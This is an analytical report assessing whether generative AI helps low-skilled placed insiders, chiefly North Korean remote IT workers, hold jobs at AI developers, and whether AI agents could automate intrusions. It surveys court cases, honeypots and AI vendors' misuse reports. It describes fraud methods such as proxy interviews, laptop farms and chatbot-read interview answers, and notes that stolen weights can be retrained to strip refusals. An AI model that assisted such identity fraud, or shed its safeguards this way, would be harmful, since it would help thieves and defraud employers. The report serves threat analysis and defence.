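# Generative AI, low-skilled insiders and automated intrusion against AI developers

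## The two threats and why AI developers are targets

AI developers, the companies and laboratories that train large AI models, can lose their secrets in the same ways as any other technology company. An insider may steal them, or an outsider may break into the network. Both kinds of theft have usually required technical skill. Generative AI, software that produces text, code, images and speech on request, may reduce the skill needed.

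The first claim is that AI lets an unskilled person pass as a competent employee, both at the interview and in the months of work after it, and even in a job that someone else was hired to do. The second is that AI can carry out most of an intrusion, meaning the unauthorised entry into a computer network and whatever the intruder does once inside.

Either claim could be true without the other. A person might keep a job with an AI system's help without knowing where the company keeps anything valuable. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to choose and take a series of actions, might move expertly through a network but have no way into it. If both claims are true, the unskilled employee has the access and the agent has the expertise to use it.

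### What an AI developer holds

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers spend heavily on the training that sets them, but anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for that training. The developer cannot take the copy back, and its safeguards offer little protection because the thief controls the computer and can train the model further until it no longer refuses requests.

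Training methods are the knowledge of how to make such a model, including the code, the choice and preparation of data, and the experiments that failed. A competitor with its own computers might prefer them to the weights because they help with the next model as well as the current one. They are also far smaller. A developer can watch for the transfer of the enormous file that holds a large model's weights, but a key idea may fit in a paragraph that an engineer reads during normal work.

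Unreleased models may have abilities that the developer has not yet worked out how to guard, so an attacker can benefit from using one early, even without copying it. Customer data include the documents and code that businesses feed into AI systems. Unlike the other targets, computing power is something a thief uses up. Someone with a stolen API key, a secret string that lets software use a paid service on its owner's account, can run a model at the owner's expense and under the owner's name.

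Governments might want weights or methods to catch up in a technology they regard as strategic, and rival companies might want the methods. Criminals can sell data, hold it to ransom or use a developer's computing power. Most of this has precedents outside AI. *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, through which eleven governments track sanctions breaches by North Korea (the DPRK), describes hacking units that steal from defence companies, often to help the country's weapons programmes. It also describes workers who, once dismissed, threatened to publish a former employer's source code or give it to a competitor. These attackers differ greatly in money and patience, so RAND, an American research organisation, grades AI developers' defences into security levels by the strength of attacker each should withstand.

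### Ways in, and what AI might add

An insider is someone whose job or contract gives them authorised access to an organisation's systems. The definition depends on access, not loyalty, so it includes placed workers, who hold jobs under false identities on behalf of someone else. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026), a legal alert for American employers, treats such workers as insider threats because the company itself issues them valid credentials. In ITPro's *Fake IT worker schemes are ramping up*, Javvad Malik of the security company KnowBe4 says they may gain access to assets including source code, customer data and intellectual property. KnowBe4 itself once hired a placed worker, who tried to load malware onto his company laptop before the company shut him out. At an AI developer, a placed worker's access would depend heavily on the job. An engineer who maintains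 the billing system does not need access to the model weights, and a careful employer would not grant it.

Initial access is the first foothold in an organisation. It may be a stolen password, a compromised device or a job. In an opinion column, *North Korea's best exploit is your org chart*, Kim (2026) points out that a company may hire a fake candidate, or a fake employer may approach a company's real employee. Her example of the fake employer is the theft of roughly $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. By Binance's account, the theft followed a months-long operation that included a bogus job interview. The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean hacking group called TraderTraitor; North Korea denies involvement.

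A handoff is the transfer of an identity, a job or a foothold from one person to another. A strong candidate may pass a job to a weak worker, or a worker may pass access to a hacker. CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion*, an analysis by two South Korean security researchers, says that some groups of North Korean workers install backdoors, hidden ways back into a system, for later operations. A handoff would link the two claims about AI, since the recipient could in principle be an AI agent.

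Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI than they would without it. If a novice completes two tasks out of ten alone and six with an AI system, while an expert completes nine alone and ten with it, the expert completes more tasks but the novice has the larger uplift. Evidence that a fraudulent worker used AI is easy to find, but by itself it doesn't establish uplift, because it doesn't show what the worker could have done without AI.

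An autonomous intrusion is a break-in in which an AI agent chooses and carries out most steps without a human directing each one. Automated attacks are not new. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017, which the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team links to a North Korean hacking unit, spread from machine to machine without human direction, but it did so by repeating one fixed procedure. It could not examine an unfamiliar network, decide what was worth taking or change its plan when something failed. In the second claim, AI makes these decisions.

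### Why skill used to be the bottleneck

Someone who cannot program may still get a programming job by forging a CV and lying well in the interview. But once colleagues read his code and managers set him deadlines, he will probably give himself away within weeks. Anyone who wanted to place a worker inside a company therefore used to need someone who could do the job, or an accomplice who would keep doing it for the worker.

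Insiders may not have to do very good work to pass as competent. Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes workers who use AI code assistants to produce mediocre code, which lets one operative hold several jobs without raising concerns about performance. But the briefing gives no measurements, and it may well describe people who could already program. An assistant that saves them time lets them do more work. The first claim depends on a separate question, which is whether an assistant can give a novice an ability he lacks.

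An intrusion also needed trained people, but because it has many stages and each can fail. The intruders must find a weakness and get in, gain wider permissions, move from one machine to the next, find what they came for, copy it out and avoid notice throughout. North Korea has dealt with this by building institutions, which a criminal working alone does not have. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, its main foreign intelligence service runs several specialised hacking groups and staffs them with talented graduates of Moranbong University.

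The 2024 theft from Munchables, an online game, shows how a missing skill can spoil an otherwise successful attack. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) recounts that the thieves, who were probably North Korean IT workers, exploited the game's payment code and took cryptocurrency then worth $62.5 million. They understood the software, but they struggled to move the cryptocurrency off the network where it sat and showed little ability to launder it, seemingly because nobody on hand knew how.

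Operatives have always faced limits besides skill, and AI does not obviously remove some of them. A worker abroad still needs a local bank account, a real person's identity documents and somebody to receive the company's laptop. Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026) quotes the security company CrowdStrike, which describes these as physical, financial and legal problems that the operatives cannot easily solve from overseas. The operatives therefore rely on facilitators, accomplices who supply identities, addresses, bank accounts or a place to keep the equipment. A laptop farm is a house full of employers' laptops, kept running so that distant workers seem to be local.

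### North Korea's remote IT workers

Most of what is known about placed workers comes from one scheme. Since about 2017 North Korea has sent IT workers into foreign companies under false identities, and the spread of remote work during the Covid-19 pandemic made this much easier, according to CSIS. The scheme brings in foreign currency, which United Nations sanctions have made hard for the country to get from many other sources. The workers' wages help pay for nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, according to the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which the law firm Baker McKenzie notes was issued jointly by eleven governments. The workers belong to teams whose managers set each worker a quota of at least $10,000 a month, and a worker may keep as little as 5 to 10 per cent of his earnings. They rely on facilitators abroad,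 and the person who wins a job is not always the one who does it.

The best-known estimate of the scheme's size is nearly $800 million for 2024, from the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. Welling and colleagues repeat it as an annual figure, but Treasury gives it only for 2024, and it matches the top of the $350 million to $800 million range in the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's report. The same report counts 1,000 to 2,000 workers abroad in early 2025 and another 450 to 1,200 inside North Korea, with an average wage of $10,000 a month. At that wage, 3,200 workers, the top of the combined range, would bring in about $384 million a year. A total of $800 million therefore implies either many more workers or earnings about twice as high, though the team calls its headcount conservative. Single networks are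 much smaller. One that used laptop farms in the United States and the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans reached more than 100 companies and made over $5 million, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*.

### How far a wage scheme can stand in for theft

A scheme built to earn wages is an imperfect proxy for theft from an AI developer. A worker in such a scheme does best by holding as many jobs as possible for as long as possible, at companies that check new staff loosely, and by avoiding attention. A thief who wants model weights needs only one employer, a place on one of perhaps a few suitable teams and one successful copy, and then no longer needs the job. The two would apply to different companies and behave differently once hired. Signs that expose wage schemes, such as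 several employers' laptops at one address, might never appear in a theft.

The workers' cases also do not directly test the first claim. The FBI's joint alert describes the workers as skilled, often with high-level IT abilities, and says they do the work themselves behind proxies who lend them an identity. Their success shows that a false identity can survive remote hiring and months of employment, but not that AI can make up for a lack of skill, because most of them may already have the skills they need.

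Analysts disagree about how separate North Korea's IT workers are from its hackers. 38 North criticises the monitoring team for treating the workers as part of the hacking programme, and argues that the two are related but sometimes distinct, with different aims and skills. Treasury takes a similar view in The Record's *US sanctions North Korean entities involved in cyberattacks and IT worker fraud*, saying that the workers usually do IT work separate from hacking, though it has seen cases where they used their privileged access to support hackers. The monitoring team says that workers also carry out attacks, and that many of them increasingly collaborate with the hacking units. It gives few details of how they collaborate, so it is unclear whether handoffs to hackers are routine or improvised.

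Theft also happens within the wage scheme. The monitoring team cites Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, which reported that extortion by dismissed workers had risen since late October 2024 and listed AI among the targeted sectors. That label could cover almost any firm with an AI product. The case of the network with 80 stolen identities is more telling. The U.S. Justice Department says that between January and April 2024, an overseas member of the network got into the laptop and files of a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, and that the stolen data included technical information under arms-export controls. The episode lasted about ten weeks, so a thief may not need to keep up the pretence for long. But the contractor made equipment, and the announcement does not mention model weights.

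### The kinds of evidence

Court files and incident reports show what people did with AI. Measuring uplift means comparing this with what they would have done without it. Only experiments make that comparison directly, but they rarely resemble a real job or a defended network, so the two kinds of source have to be used for different purposes.

| Kind of evidence | What one can learn from it | What it leaves open |
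|---|---|---|
| Investigations and court records | How placed workers won and kept real jobs, and who did which part | Schemes that nobody caught; how able the worker was without AI |
| Usage records and surveys | What placed workers ask AI systems to do, and how often | Whether they could have managed alone |
| Experiments with people | The size of the uplift on set tasks | Whether it lasts for months among colleagues |
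| Laboratory tests, often in cyber ranges (simulated networks for trying out attacks safely) | How many stages of an intrusion an agent completes unaided | How it fares against defenders who notice and respond |
| Real intrusions | Whether attackers already use AI in this way, and with what results | How common it is, and how much the humans contributed |
| Incidents at AI companies | What thieves have gone after there, and by which route | Thefts that the company missed or kept quiet |
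| Threat models, structured accounts of who might attack and how | Which combinations of steps a defence has to stop | Whether the assumptions about attackers are right |

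## Investigations and court records: one person wins the job, another does it

In North Korea's scheme, several people can fill the role of one employee. One supplies the name, another sits the interview, someone else keeps the laptop running in an American house, and others write the code. They may make three kinds of handoff. A hacking crew may steal a developer's identity and give it to someone to use in a job application. A person who interviews well may win a job and leave the work to somebody else. A worker inside a company may give his access to a more skilled team, which then breaks in further.

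Investigators have the best evidence for the handoff of jobs, in which one person wins the job and another does it. They have watched recruiters try to arrange this and have found traces of it on company computers. They have also shown that workers apply under stolen identities, though the evidence that the country's own hackers supply those identities is weaker. The claim that workers pass their access to an intrusion team is mostly an inference from contacts between the two groups and a few official statements.

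The handoff of jobs matters most for the claim that AI lets an unskilled person pass as competent, because the person who takes over a job has not had to show that he could win it. If he lacks the skill to do the job, he needs colleagues or an AI system to hide that.

### Where the identities come from

*DeceptiveDevelopment* (Havránek and Kálnai, 2025), a paper by two employees of the security company ESET for the Virus Bulletin security conference, compares the hackers with the IT workers seeking jobs. The title is ESET's name for a North Korea-aligned group of hackers that has been active since at least 2023. Its members pose as recruiters, approach software developers (often ones who work on cryptocurrency) and draw them into sham interviews that put malware on their computers. ESET calls the IT workers' activity WageMole. The hackers could help the IT workers, because some of the sham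 interviews begin with a long form that collects the details a false applicant needs about a real person's identity and qualifications.

ESET studied the hackers using reports from its own security products, and it took apart the malware and some of the code that ran the group's servers. The paper's account of the workers relies on work schedules, fake CVs, messages to clients and other material that the workers had left open to the public or that other researchers had shared. Because of agreements with the people who shared information, ESET does not say exactly where this material came from, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

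Several pieces of evidence connect the groups. Earlier researchers had found email accounts that both groups used, and fake recruiters and IT workers who followed each other on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. ESET found more examples of such patterns. It also found that somebody had used an email address from one of the hackers' servers to advertise for a "virtual assistant". The hackers normally advertise cryptocurrency jobs, but this advertisement resembled the workers' attempts to find facilitators. ESET concludes with medium confidence that the groups are separate but most likely collaborate, and says it does not know how they are linked. That caution seems right, because a shared email account suggests that two groups had contact or drew on the same stock of accounts, but doesn't show what one gave the other.

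Havránek and Kálnai say only that workers may reuse the identity information applicants enter in the hackers' forms. On its blog, WeLiveSecurity, ESET states more firmly that the workers do use information the hackers have gathered. It credits the security company Zscaler with confirming, in November 2024, that fraudsters had used victims' identities to get remote jobs. Its other named source for the link is an investigation by Heiner García. He later helped run two honeypots, traps in which researchers watch an attacker at work, so those operations are not a fully independent check on ESET's conclusion.

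Workers also have other suppliers. *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, a study by the security company Recorded Future, describes North Korean workers, probably in China, who bought American and Ukrainian identities and used a paid service that makes identity cards. They were also present in online channels that sell data collected by password-stealing malware. Group-IB, another security company, found an archive of ready-made personas, one with a generated Californian driving licence. A note in the archive suggested that an account on a freelancing website had come from a broker, though Group-IB could not verify the sale. The company thinks workers may have passed such personas to one another.

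Who stole the documents matters little to an employer checking them, but it matters more for judging the adversary. If the hackers regularly supplied the workers with identities, the two groups would already have a working relationship, and a worker passing access to the hackers would be more plausible.

### The Chapman case

In July 2025 a court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Litchfield Park, Arizona, to 102 months in prison. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), she had helped North Korean workers get remote jobs at more than 300 American companies under stolen identities, and the scheme brought in over $17 million for her and for North Korea. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops, and Chapman had sent 49 devices abroad. The workers also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies.

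The scheme ran from October 2020 to October 2023. According to a Justice Department court filing, Chapman helped workers check that stolen identity details were valid and ran a laptop farm in her homes. Tsui reports 68 stolen identities in *Arizona woman sentenced in North Korean tech-worker scheme*, so workers used each one at four or five companies on average. When Chapman pleaded guilty, the Justice Department noted that the workers often got their jobs through temporary staffing companies or other contractors. Such arrangements put another firm between a company and the person who does its work.

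About two of those three years had passed before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The scheme therefore did not need a modern chatbot to start or to keep people employed long enough to earn real money, which makes it a useful baseline for judging uplift. If most of the workers were already able programmers, as the eleven governments' alert of July 2026 suggests, AI may only have made them faster. It could matter far more to a group with plenty of identities and laptops but few programmers.

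### The interview and the work

A proxy interview is a job interview taken by someone other than the person who will do the work. Among the workers' exposed files, Havránek and Kálnai found scripts for recruiting people to take such interviews. In the scripts, the workers offered 10 to 20 per cent of the salary to people who would lend their identities, and sometimes attend interviews or keep a work computer in a country that would raise less suspicion. In one case the workers looked specifically for Ukrainian developers, whom they thought employers were more likely to hire.

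*Smile, You’re on Camera*, by Eldritch and García, describes an offer of this kind that a recruiter sent to dozens of developers on GitHub. He said that he had about four interviews a day and wanted someone to attend them under his name and with his CV, and that a team of five experienced developers could then do the technical work. García replied, posing as one of the recipients. On a call, the recruiter offered him 20 per cent of the salary if he attended the interviews, or 10 per cent if he only lent his identity and laptop and the recruiter did the interviews himself.

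Under these terms, the recruiter would pay an extra tenth of the salary for somebody else to take the interview. An AI system that got him through interviews without another person's help would therefore save him about that much per job, as well as the trouble of finding and managing a partner. This is one recruiter's offer, and other teams may pay more for someone convincing to appear in interviews. Eldritch mentions a cut of 35 per cent in his general account of such arrangements.

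The laptops García offered were actually monitored virtual machines controlled by Eldritch and the security company ANY.RUN. The recruiter connected to one. A second operator connected later, after the recruiter had told García that a team member would try the machine. The researchers kept crashing the machines to prevent harm and gain time, and neither operator reached a real employer. The operation therefore recorded people arranging to share a job, but ended before anyone did the work.

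DTEX, which sells software for detecting insider threats, has evidence from inside companies. In CyberScoop's *The North Korea worker problem is bigger than you think*, its president, Mohan Koo, says that the scheme uses one person's identity and skills to win a job, after which others do the work through remote connections. DTEX found that suspected workers stayed logged in for six or seven days on average, and in one case for three weeks. It also saw bursts of activity that it attributes to shift changes or to several people working side by side. The bursts matter because a long login alone could just mean that somebody left a computer on. Koo says that some of these employees do better work than most, which would make sense if several people are sharing one job.

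The July 2026 alert from the FBI and its partners lists similar signs: the person an employer deals with may change with the time of day, a single account may connect from several places within a short period, and the recorded hours may be unnaturally high. The governments add that workers increasingly use proxies to take interviews and even to meet employers in person. They also recommend in-person interviews, although a proxy could attend those too. A meeting confirms that a real person exists and can talk about the job, but the employer still has to check that the same person does the work afterwards.

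The workers Recorded Future studied seem to have relied less on proxies. They took many of the interviews themselves, copied the questions into a chatbot and read out its answers, often word for word and even when they were wrong. One cluster applied to more than 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025. Across several clusters, operators used at least 22 false personas and very probably held jobs at ten or more organisations. These figures cover different groups of operators, so they can't be combined into a success rate.

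In one recording, an operator took an interview under one name while logged in to the email and chat of an AI company that employed him under another. Other evidence shows operators helping one another with their jobs. During a technical meeting, one operator was chatting with a contact who would soon be away for a birthday and who advised him to find an easy assignment for that period. Recorded Future infers that the contact had been helping with the work. If so, this was a partial handoff, in which the operator kept the job and attended the meetings but relied partly on the skill of someone the employer had never met.

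*Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2* describes a second honeypot, in which Eldritch and García invented a cryptocurrency startup and hired three suspected North Korean workers. They found the first through a recruiter, and each new hire recommended the next. The same three people attended the interviews and the daily meetings, so this was not a proxy arrangement. But they struggled with the work, looking up basic matters, asking a chatbot about things they did not understand, and writing faulty code. One seemed to depend on live translation software and panicked as his turn to speak approached, which the researchers attributed to the software failing.

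These workers seemed much less capable than Koo's excellent employees. Teams probably differ in ability, but the researchers also made the honeypot's workers look worse than they were by cutting their network connections, making the mouse cursor disappear and wiping unsaved work. The researchers wanted to hire them, so getting through the interviews proves very little. Still, the three come closer than the other workers described here to the person in the first claim, someone who holds a technical job with limited skill and an AI system to ask. A real employer might have dismissed them within weeks or taken much longer to notice their limited skill.

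### Why the length of a job matters

That difference has a large effect on the scale of a scheme. Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, states that in the long run the average number of jobs a group holds at once depends on two things:

jobs held at once = jobs won per month × months each job lasts

A hypothetical group that wins two jobs a month, and whose workers are dismissed after one month, holds two jobs at a time. If each job lasted six months, the group would hold 12 while still winning only two a month. An AI system that writes passable code could therefore multiply the size of a scheme by helping workers keep their jobs longer, even if it never helped anyone win one.

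Chapman's case allows a rough estimate of how many jobs the group held at once, though the monthly pay is a guess. Fortune (2025) gives totals of 309 companies and $17.1 million over the three years, or between eight and nine companies a month and about $55,000 from each. At $10,000 a month, a job lasted about five and a half months and the group held around 47 at a time, while at $5,000 a job lasted about eleven months and the group held around 95. Investigators found more than 90 laptops, but this does not settle which estimate is closer, because the scheme may have grown and some laptops may have remained after the jobs ended.

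The two factors compete for an operator's time. The operators Recorded Future described put new applications ahead of meetings at the jobs they already had, and managers complained about their absences and poor performance. This may be sensible for someone who expects to lose each job soon. If AI did more of the daily work, an operator could keep his existing jobs and still have time to apply for others, so both factors might rise together. The number of jobs would still be limited, because each one also needs a laptop, someone to look after it, and usually a person who can appear at meetings.

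Longer jobs matter to a thief for a different reason. He needs only one job, but it has to last until he has found what he wants and gained access to it. The intrusion at the Californian defence contractor lasted ten weeks, which is more time than a worker who gave himself away in the first month would have had.

### From a worker's access to a break-in

Workers certainly steal, but in the accounts cited here they do it themselves, and none shows a worker giving his access to someone more skilled. The July 2026 alert lists theft of data and cryptocurrency among workers' activities. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that American, Japanese and South Korean authorities believe some workers take a direct part in malicious cyber activity, particularly in the blockchain industry. According to a sentencing memorandum quoted in Fortune, an IT worker in Chapman's case stole data from some of the companies.

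The Munchables theft even suggests the opposite. The probable IT workers behind it apparently did not hand the operation to one of North Korea's established hacking groups, which would presumably have handled the laundering better. But one case cannot show how the country usually works, and the thieves may have been acting for themselves.

The most direct support for this handoff is still the statements by the U.S. Treasury Department and the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team that some workers help the hackers. Neither traces a case at one company from the hiring to the break-in. DTEX reports that workers use their access at one company to get into a partner's systems. That would be a wider breach, but again the workers may be doing it themselves rather than handing access to the hackers. Koo calls planted backdoors and sabotage hypothetical, though he thinks it inconceivable that they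 will never happen.

Technical links between the hacking groups are stronger, but most don't involve the placed workers. Havránek and Kálnai found that one of the fake recruiters' programs shares large portions of its code with malware that Lazarus, North Korea's best-known hacking group, used in 2022. The recruiters' server files also contain an email address that Silent Push, a security company, connected to a web domain. Lazarus registered that domain a few hours before the theft of about $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. This suggests that the fake recruiters share tools and accounts with more capable hackers, but it does not show that someone on Bybit's payroll let the hackers in.

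Eldritch and García report no attempt by their three employees to bring in an intrusion team. But the researchers' company was only a front, and the workers spent a short time on machines that kept failing, so a patient group would have had little reason to act. The workers connected through servers that the researchers believe North Korean operatives run, one of which already had a long record in databases of malicious activity. Shared servers are consistent with cooperation between workers and intrusion teams, but also with one organisation buying equipment for everyone.

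Although the record is thin, a handoff of access would need little preparation. The placed worker already uses the company's laptop remotely, and other people often control it too. DomainTools' *From Laptops to Laundromats* describes a facilitator named Wang who received companies' laptops, installed unauthorised software on them and managed login details. Anyone with those details could give access to a hacker as easily as to another programmer. The obstacle is more likely to be organisational, because a team with a wage quota may not want to risk a steady salary for a theft that benefits another unit.

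### Who appears in the record

All of these sources depend on someone making a mistake. ESET studied workers who left their files publicly accessible, and the honeypots caught recruiters who advertised to strangers. Rob Schuett, who directs insider investigations at DTEX, says in the CyberScoop interview, "We're only really catching the dumb ones". He has a commercial reason to suggest that many more remain hidden, but the sources do over-represent careless people. They are most likely to miss the kind of insider who should most worry an AI developer, one who holds a single job, works carefully and leaves after one theft.

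Prosecutors also rarely establish what AI contributed. To convict a facilitator like Chapman, they need evidence about false identities, laptops and payments, not about whether the person behind a stolen name wrote his own code, had help from a colleague or copied it from a chatbot. A defendant who only looked after the equipment may not know how the code was written.

Group-IB found a large collection of prepared answers to job advertisements, along with chatbot prompts for producing natural English. It suspects that the workers drafted many of the answers with a chatbot. But the files' timestamps go back to 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the workers probably prepared standard answers another way at first. AI seems to have improved an existing routine for that task. Testing whether AI also helped with the work itself would require the start and end dates of many fraudulent jobs, from before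 and after chatbots became common. If the jobs had grown longer, that would suggest AI had helped, though employers have also become more watchful over the same years, which would tend to shorten them.

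## Usage records and surveys: how placed workers rely on AI

The company that runs a placed worker's chatbot may have a record of every question he asked it. AI developers search these records for misuse, ban the accounts they catch and sometimes publish what the account holders were doing. A company that runs login systems can see which AI services a worker signs in to, and a security company can watch what happens on an employer's network.

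The sources broadly agree on what workers use AI for, but disagree on whether the workers could have managed without it.

### Anthropic's August 2025 case

The fullest account of how placed workers use AI from day to day is in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigated what it describes only as a large number of accounts belonging to North Korean IT workers. It found some through public reporting on the scheme and more through information that companies share privately. It then divided the activity on those accounts by subject:

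| Activity | Share |
|---|---|
| Frontend development (the part of a website or app that users see) | 61% |
| General programming and scripting | 26% |
| Interview preparation | 10% |
| Backend development (the servers and systems behind it) | 3% |

By a separate estimate, about 80 per cent of the use was consistent with active employment. The workers therefore used Claude mostly to do jobs they already had rather than to win new ones, which could help them keep those jobs longer.

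These are shares of activity, so a few heavy users could account for most of it, and Anthropic does not say how many accounts or jobs it examined. The four categories add up to 100 per cent, but none covers messages to colleagues, although Anthropic reports that the workers relied on Claude for those too. The three software categories come to 90 per cent, more than the 80 per cent Anthropic connects with active jobs, so some of the code may have been for portfolios or for the tests employers set applicants.

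AI developers also employ people to do frontend work, for instance on the website where customers use their chatbot. But that work is quite different from training the models or maintaining the computers that store the weights. Anthropic's figures have no category for either of those jobs, so they are poor evidence that an unskilled person could do them with AI's help.

Anthropic concludes that the workers' competence was "simulated rather than possessed". It reports that they could not build basic frontend components without step-by-step guidance, and that they needed Claude for routine debugging, writing professional emails and understanding what their colleagues meant. Its examples are simulated, so they are presumably not the workers' exact words. In them, workers ask how to use Outlook, what an emoticon means, and what somebody meant by the first picnic of the season.

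North Korea used to train its IT workers for years at places such as Kim Il Sung University, which probably limited how many it could send out. Anthropic argues that Claude and other models have effectively removed this limit. If Anthropic is right, AI has already let unskilled people pass as competent in real jobs.

But Anthropic's records can't support all of this. Anthropic relies on public reporting for the statement that the workers held jobs at Fortune 500 companies, and prompts can't show whether a worker's employer was satisfied. Anthropic also strengthens its claim during the case study, first writing that the workers "appear unable" to perform basic technical tasks without AI and later that they "cannot" write basic code. The workers' questions make the first claim a reasonable impression, but to establish the second, Anthropic would need to have seen them try to code without help,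 which it doesn't report.

### From a false background to several jobs at once

Other companies also report workers using AI before, during and after hiring. Workers in the group Microsoft calls Jasper Sleet built false backgrounds by asking AI systems to suggest names that would suit a given nationality and to pick out the skills that job advertisements required. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) also describes CVs that show the same AI-generated face under different names.

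Workers also use AI to invent other people and organisations. In OpenAI's February 2025 case study *Deceptive Employment Scheme*, the account holders created extra personas to act as referees for the applicants. CrowdStrike found more recently, according to SiliconANGLE, that one North Korean group built fake companies, with AI-generated websites, to support its insiders. An employer who checks an applicant's references may therefore be contacting a fake person or company.

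OpenAI's account holders appear to have generated answers to technical and behavioural interview questions, though OpenAI did not see them use its speech tools. Workers may also practise with AI beforehand. Okta's April 2025 study, *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams*, found that facilitators had signed in to services in which an AI system conducts a mock interview and criticises the candidate's performance. Okta, which sells login and identity systems, could not see what the facilitators did there and inferred it from what each service offers.

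The sources are less certain about whether workers use software that changes a person's face during a video call. Okta mentions recordings of suspected workers using it. CrowdStrike, quoted in *North Korean IT worker infiltrations exploded 220% over the past 12 months* (Gerut, 2025), considers its use "very likely". *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the security company Nisos had infiltrated a cell that relied on AI for its interviews.

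Once a worker has the job, his uses of AI become more ordinary. OpenAI saw account holders use AI to write code, fix faults and compose messages to coworkers. Microsoft adds that workers use it to translate documents and answer technical questions in areas they don't know. It notes that many honest employees use AI in the same way, for example to help reply to an email. A placed worker also has to sound like the same invented person in every email, chat and document, and he has more to explain than an honest employee does. OpenAI saw account holders ask for cover stories for avoiding video calls, working odd hours or connecting from countries the employer did not allow.

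Holding several jobs at once takes organisation as well as skill. Okta found facilitators using services that combine many phone, email and chat accounts and translate or summarise the conversations. With these services, a small group could arrange interviews for dozens of workers, each with several personas. According to Gerut, CrowdStrike found that chatbots also help workers keep up with chat and email at several employers. Anthropic thinks that each worker can probably hold more jobs with AI than without. None of these companies reports how many jobs each worker held before and after chatbots became available. In Chapman's scheme, much of which came before ChatGPT, workers already used each stolen identity at several companies.

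People still run these operations. When Microsoft published its report, it had not seen any attackers use AI agents on a large scale, which it attributed mainly to unreliability and operational limits. The workers came closest to automation in their job applications. *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (June 2025), OpenAI's follow-up to its earlier report of the same title, describes operators who tried to generate CVs automatically from job descriptions and persona profiles. ITPro reports that workers send as many as 60 applications a day. A chatbot can easily write that many cover letters, but a person still has to attend the interviews.

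### Interviews, hires and what the counts include

In Okta's *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, Conant and Tilley (2025) linked more than 130 identities to over 6,500 first interviews at more than 5,000 companies up to the middle of 2025, or about 50 first interviews per identity. They estimate that at most 10 per cent led to a further interview, or no more than about five per identity, but they are less confident in this part of their data. They do not know how many interviews led to a job, but they saw signs that people had started work at multiple organisations.

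These figures make AI look more useful for getting a first interview than for passing one. But many honest applicants also fail the first interview, and Conant and Tilley don't report their failure rate. Interviewers may also have become more suspicious. In any case, a low success rate does little harm to a group that can produce applications with little effort.

From mid-2023, the workers interviewed much more often at AI companies and at other businesses adding AI to their products. Conant and Tilley think they were probably following the growth in AI jobs rather than targeting AI. An AI developer that hires remotely should therefore expect such applicants even if nobody in North Korea has decided to steal from it. Some would get jobs with sensitive access by chance.

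Okta does not say exactly how it collected these data, because it does not want to alert the workers. It acknowledges that the workers resemble people with no connection to North Korea who secretly hold several remote jobs. It uses technical evidence, patterns of behaviour and reports from employers to tell the two groups apart, but outsiders cannot check how often it confuses them.

CrowdStrike (2025) announced in August 2025 that workers from the group it calls Famous Chollima had infiltrated more than 320 companies in the previous 12 months by using generative AI at every stage of hiring and employment. It put the increase at 220 per cent, which implies about 100 companies the year before. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Gerut that his team was investigating about one incident a day, which roughly matches the new total.

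CrowdStrike credits AI for the workers' success, but a count of infiltrated companies can't establish the cause. The count would also rise if CrowdStrike gained customers, if employers learned what to look for, or if North Korea sent out more workers. CrowdStrike's earlier total was about the same as the yearly average for Chapman's scheme alone, which suggests that CrowdStrike missed many infiltrations then and that some of the increase may come from better detection.

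CrowdStrike's newer figures measure other things. Its Global Threat Report (CrowdStrike, 2026) states that Famous Chollima's activity more than doubled. Its June report on technology companies (CrowdStrike, 2026) attributes to the group 47 per cent of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions, in which a person actively works inside the victim's systems. The group's share could rise because other groups did less. CrowdStrike's summary of its latest threat-hunting research (CrowdStrike, 2026) gives no new number of infiltrated companies. The *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (CrowdStrike, 2026) now counts automated attacks together with interactive ones, so its totals cannot be compared directly with earlier ones.

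The name Famous Chollima also covers more than placed workers. Anthropic lists it among the names for the fake recruiters who put malware on developers' computers, and CrowdStrike uses it for attacks on cryptocurrency companies, so more activity by the group does not necessarily mean more fraudulent hires.

### How skilled are the workers?

Okta agrees with Anthropic that AI keeps people with little ability in software jobs, and calls the workers "minimally skilled". But the FBI's joint alert of July 2026 says that they "often possess high-level skills". Gerut's account supports the alert, since it describes a state that trains boys and young men in technology and sends them to elite schools before posting them abroad. Neither side has published enough to settle the matter, because the alert gives no figures or cases and Okta could not see any of the workers' code.

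Basic questions are weak evidence of low skill, because honest developers ask them too. An experienced programmer may ask how to install a new language, and anyone who joins a project may ask how to set it up. One of Anthropic's examples is about running Kafka, which passes data between programs, on Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines. A complete beginner would probably not know to ask that. The questions about Outlook and the picnic suggest that someone is new to foreign offices or to English, which might also be true of a very capable graduate from Pyongyang.

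Anthropic could test its interpretation by comparing these accounts with those of honest developers in similar jobs, but the report contains no such comparison. If both groups asked for step-by-step help about equally often, the workers' questions would be weak evidence about their ability.

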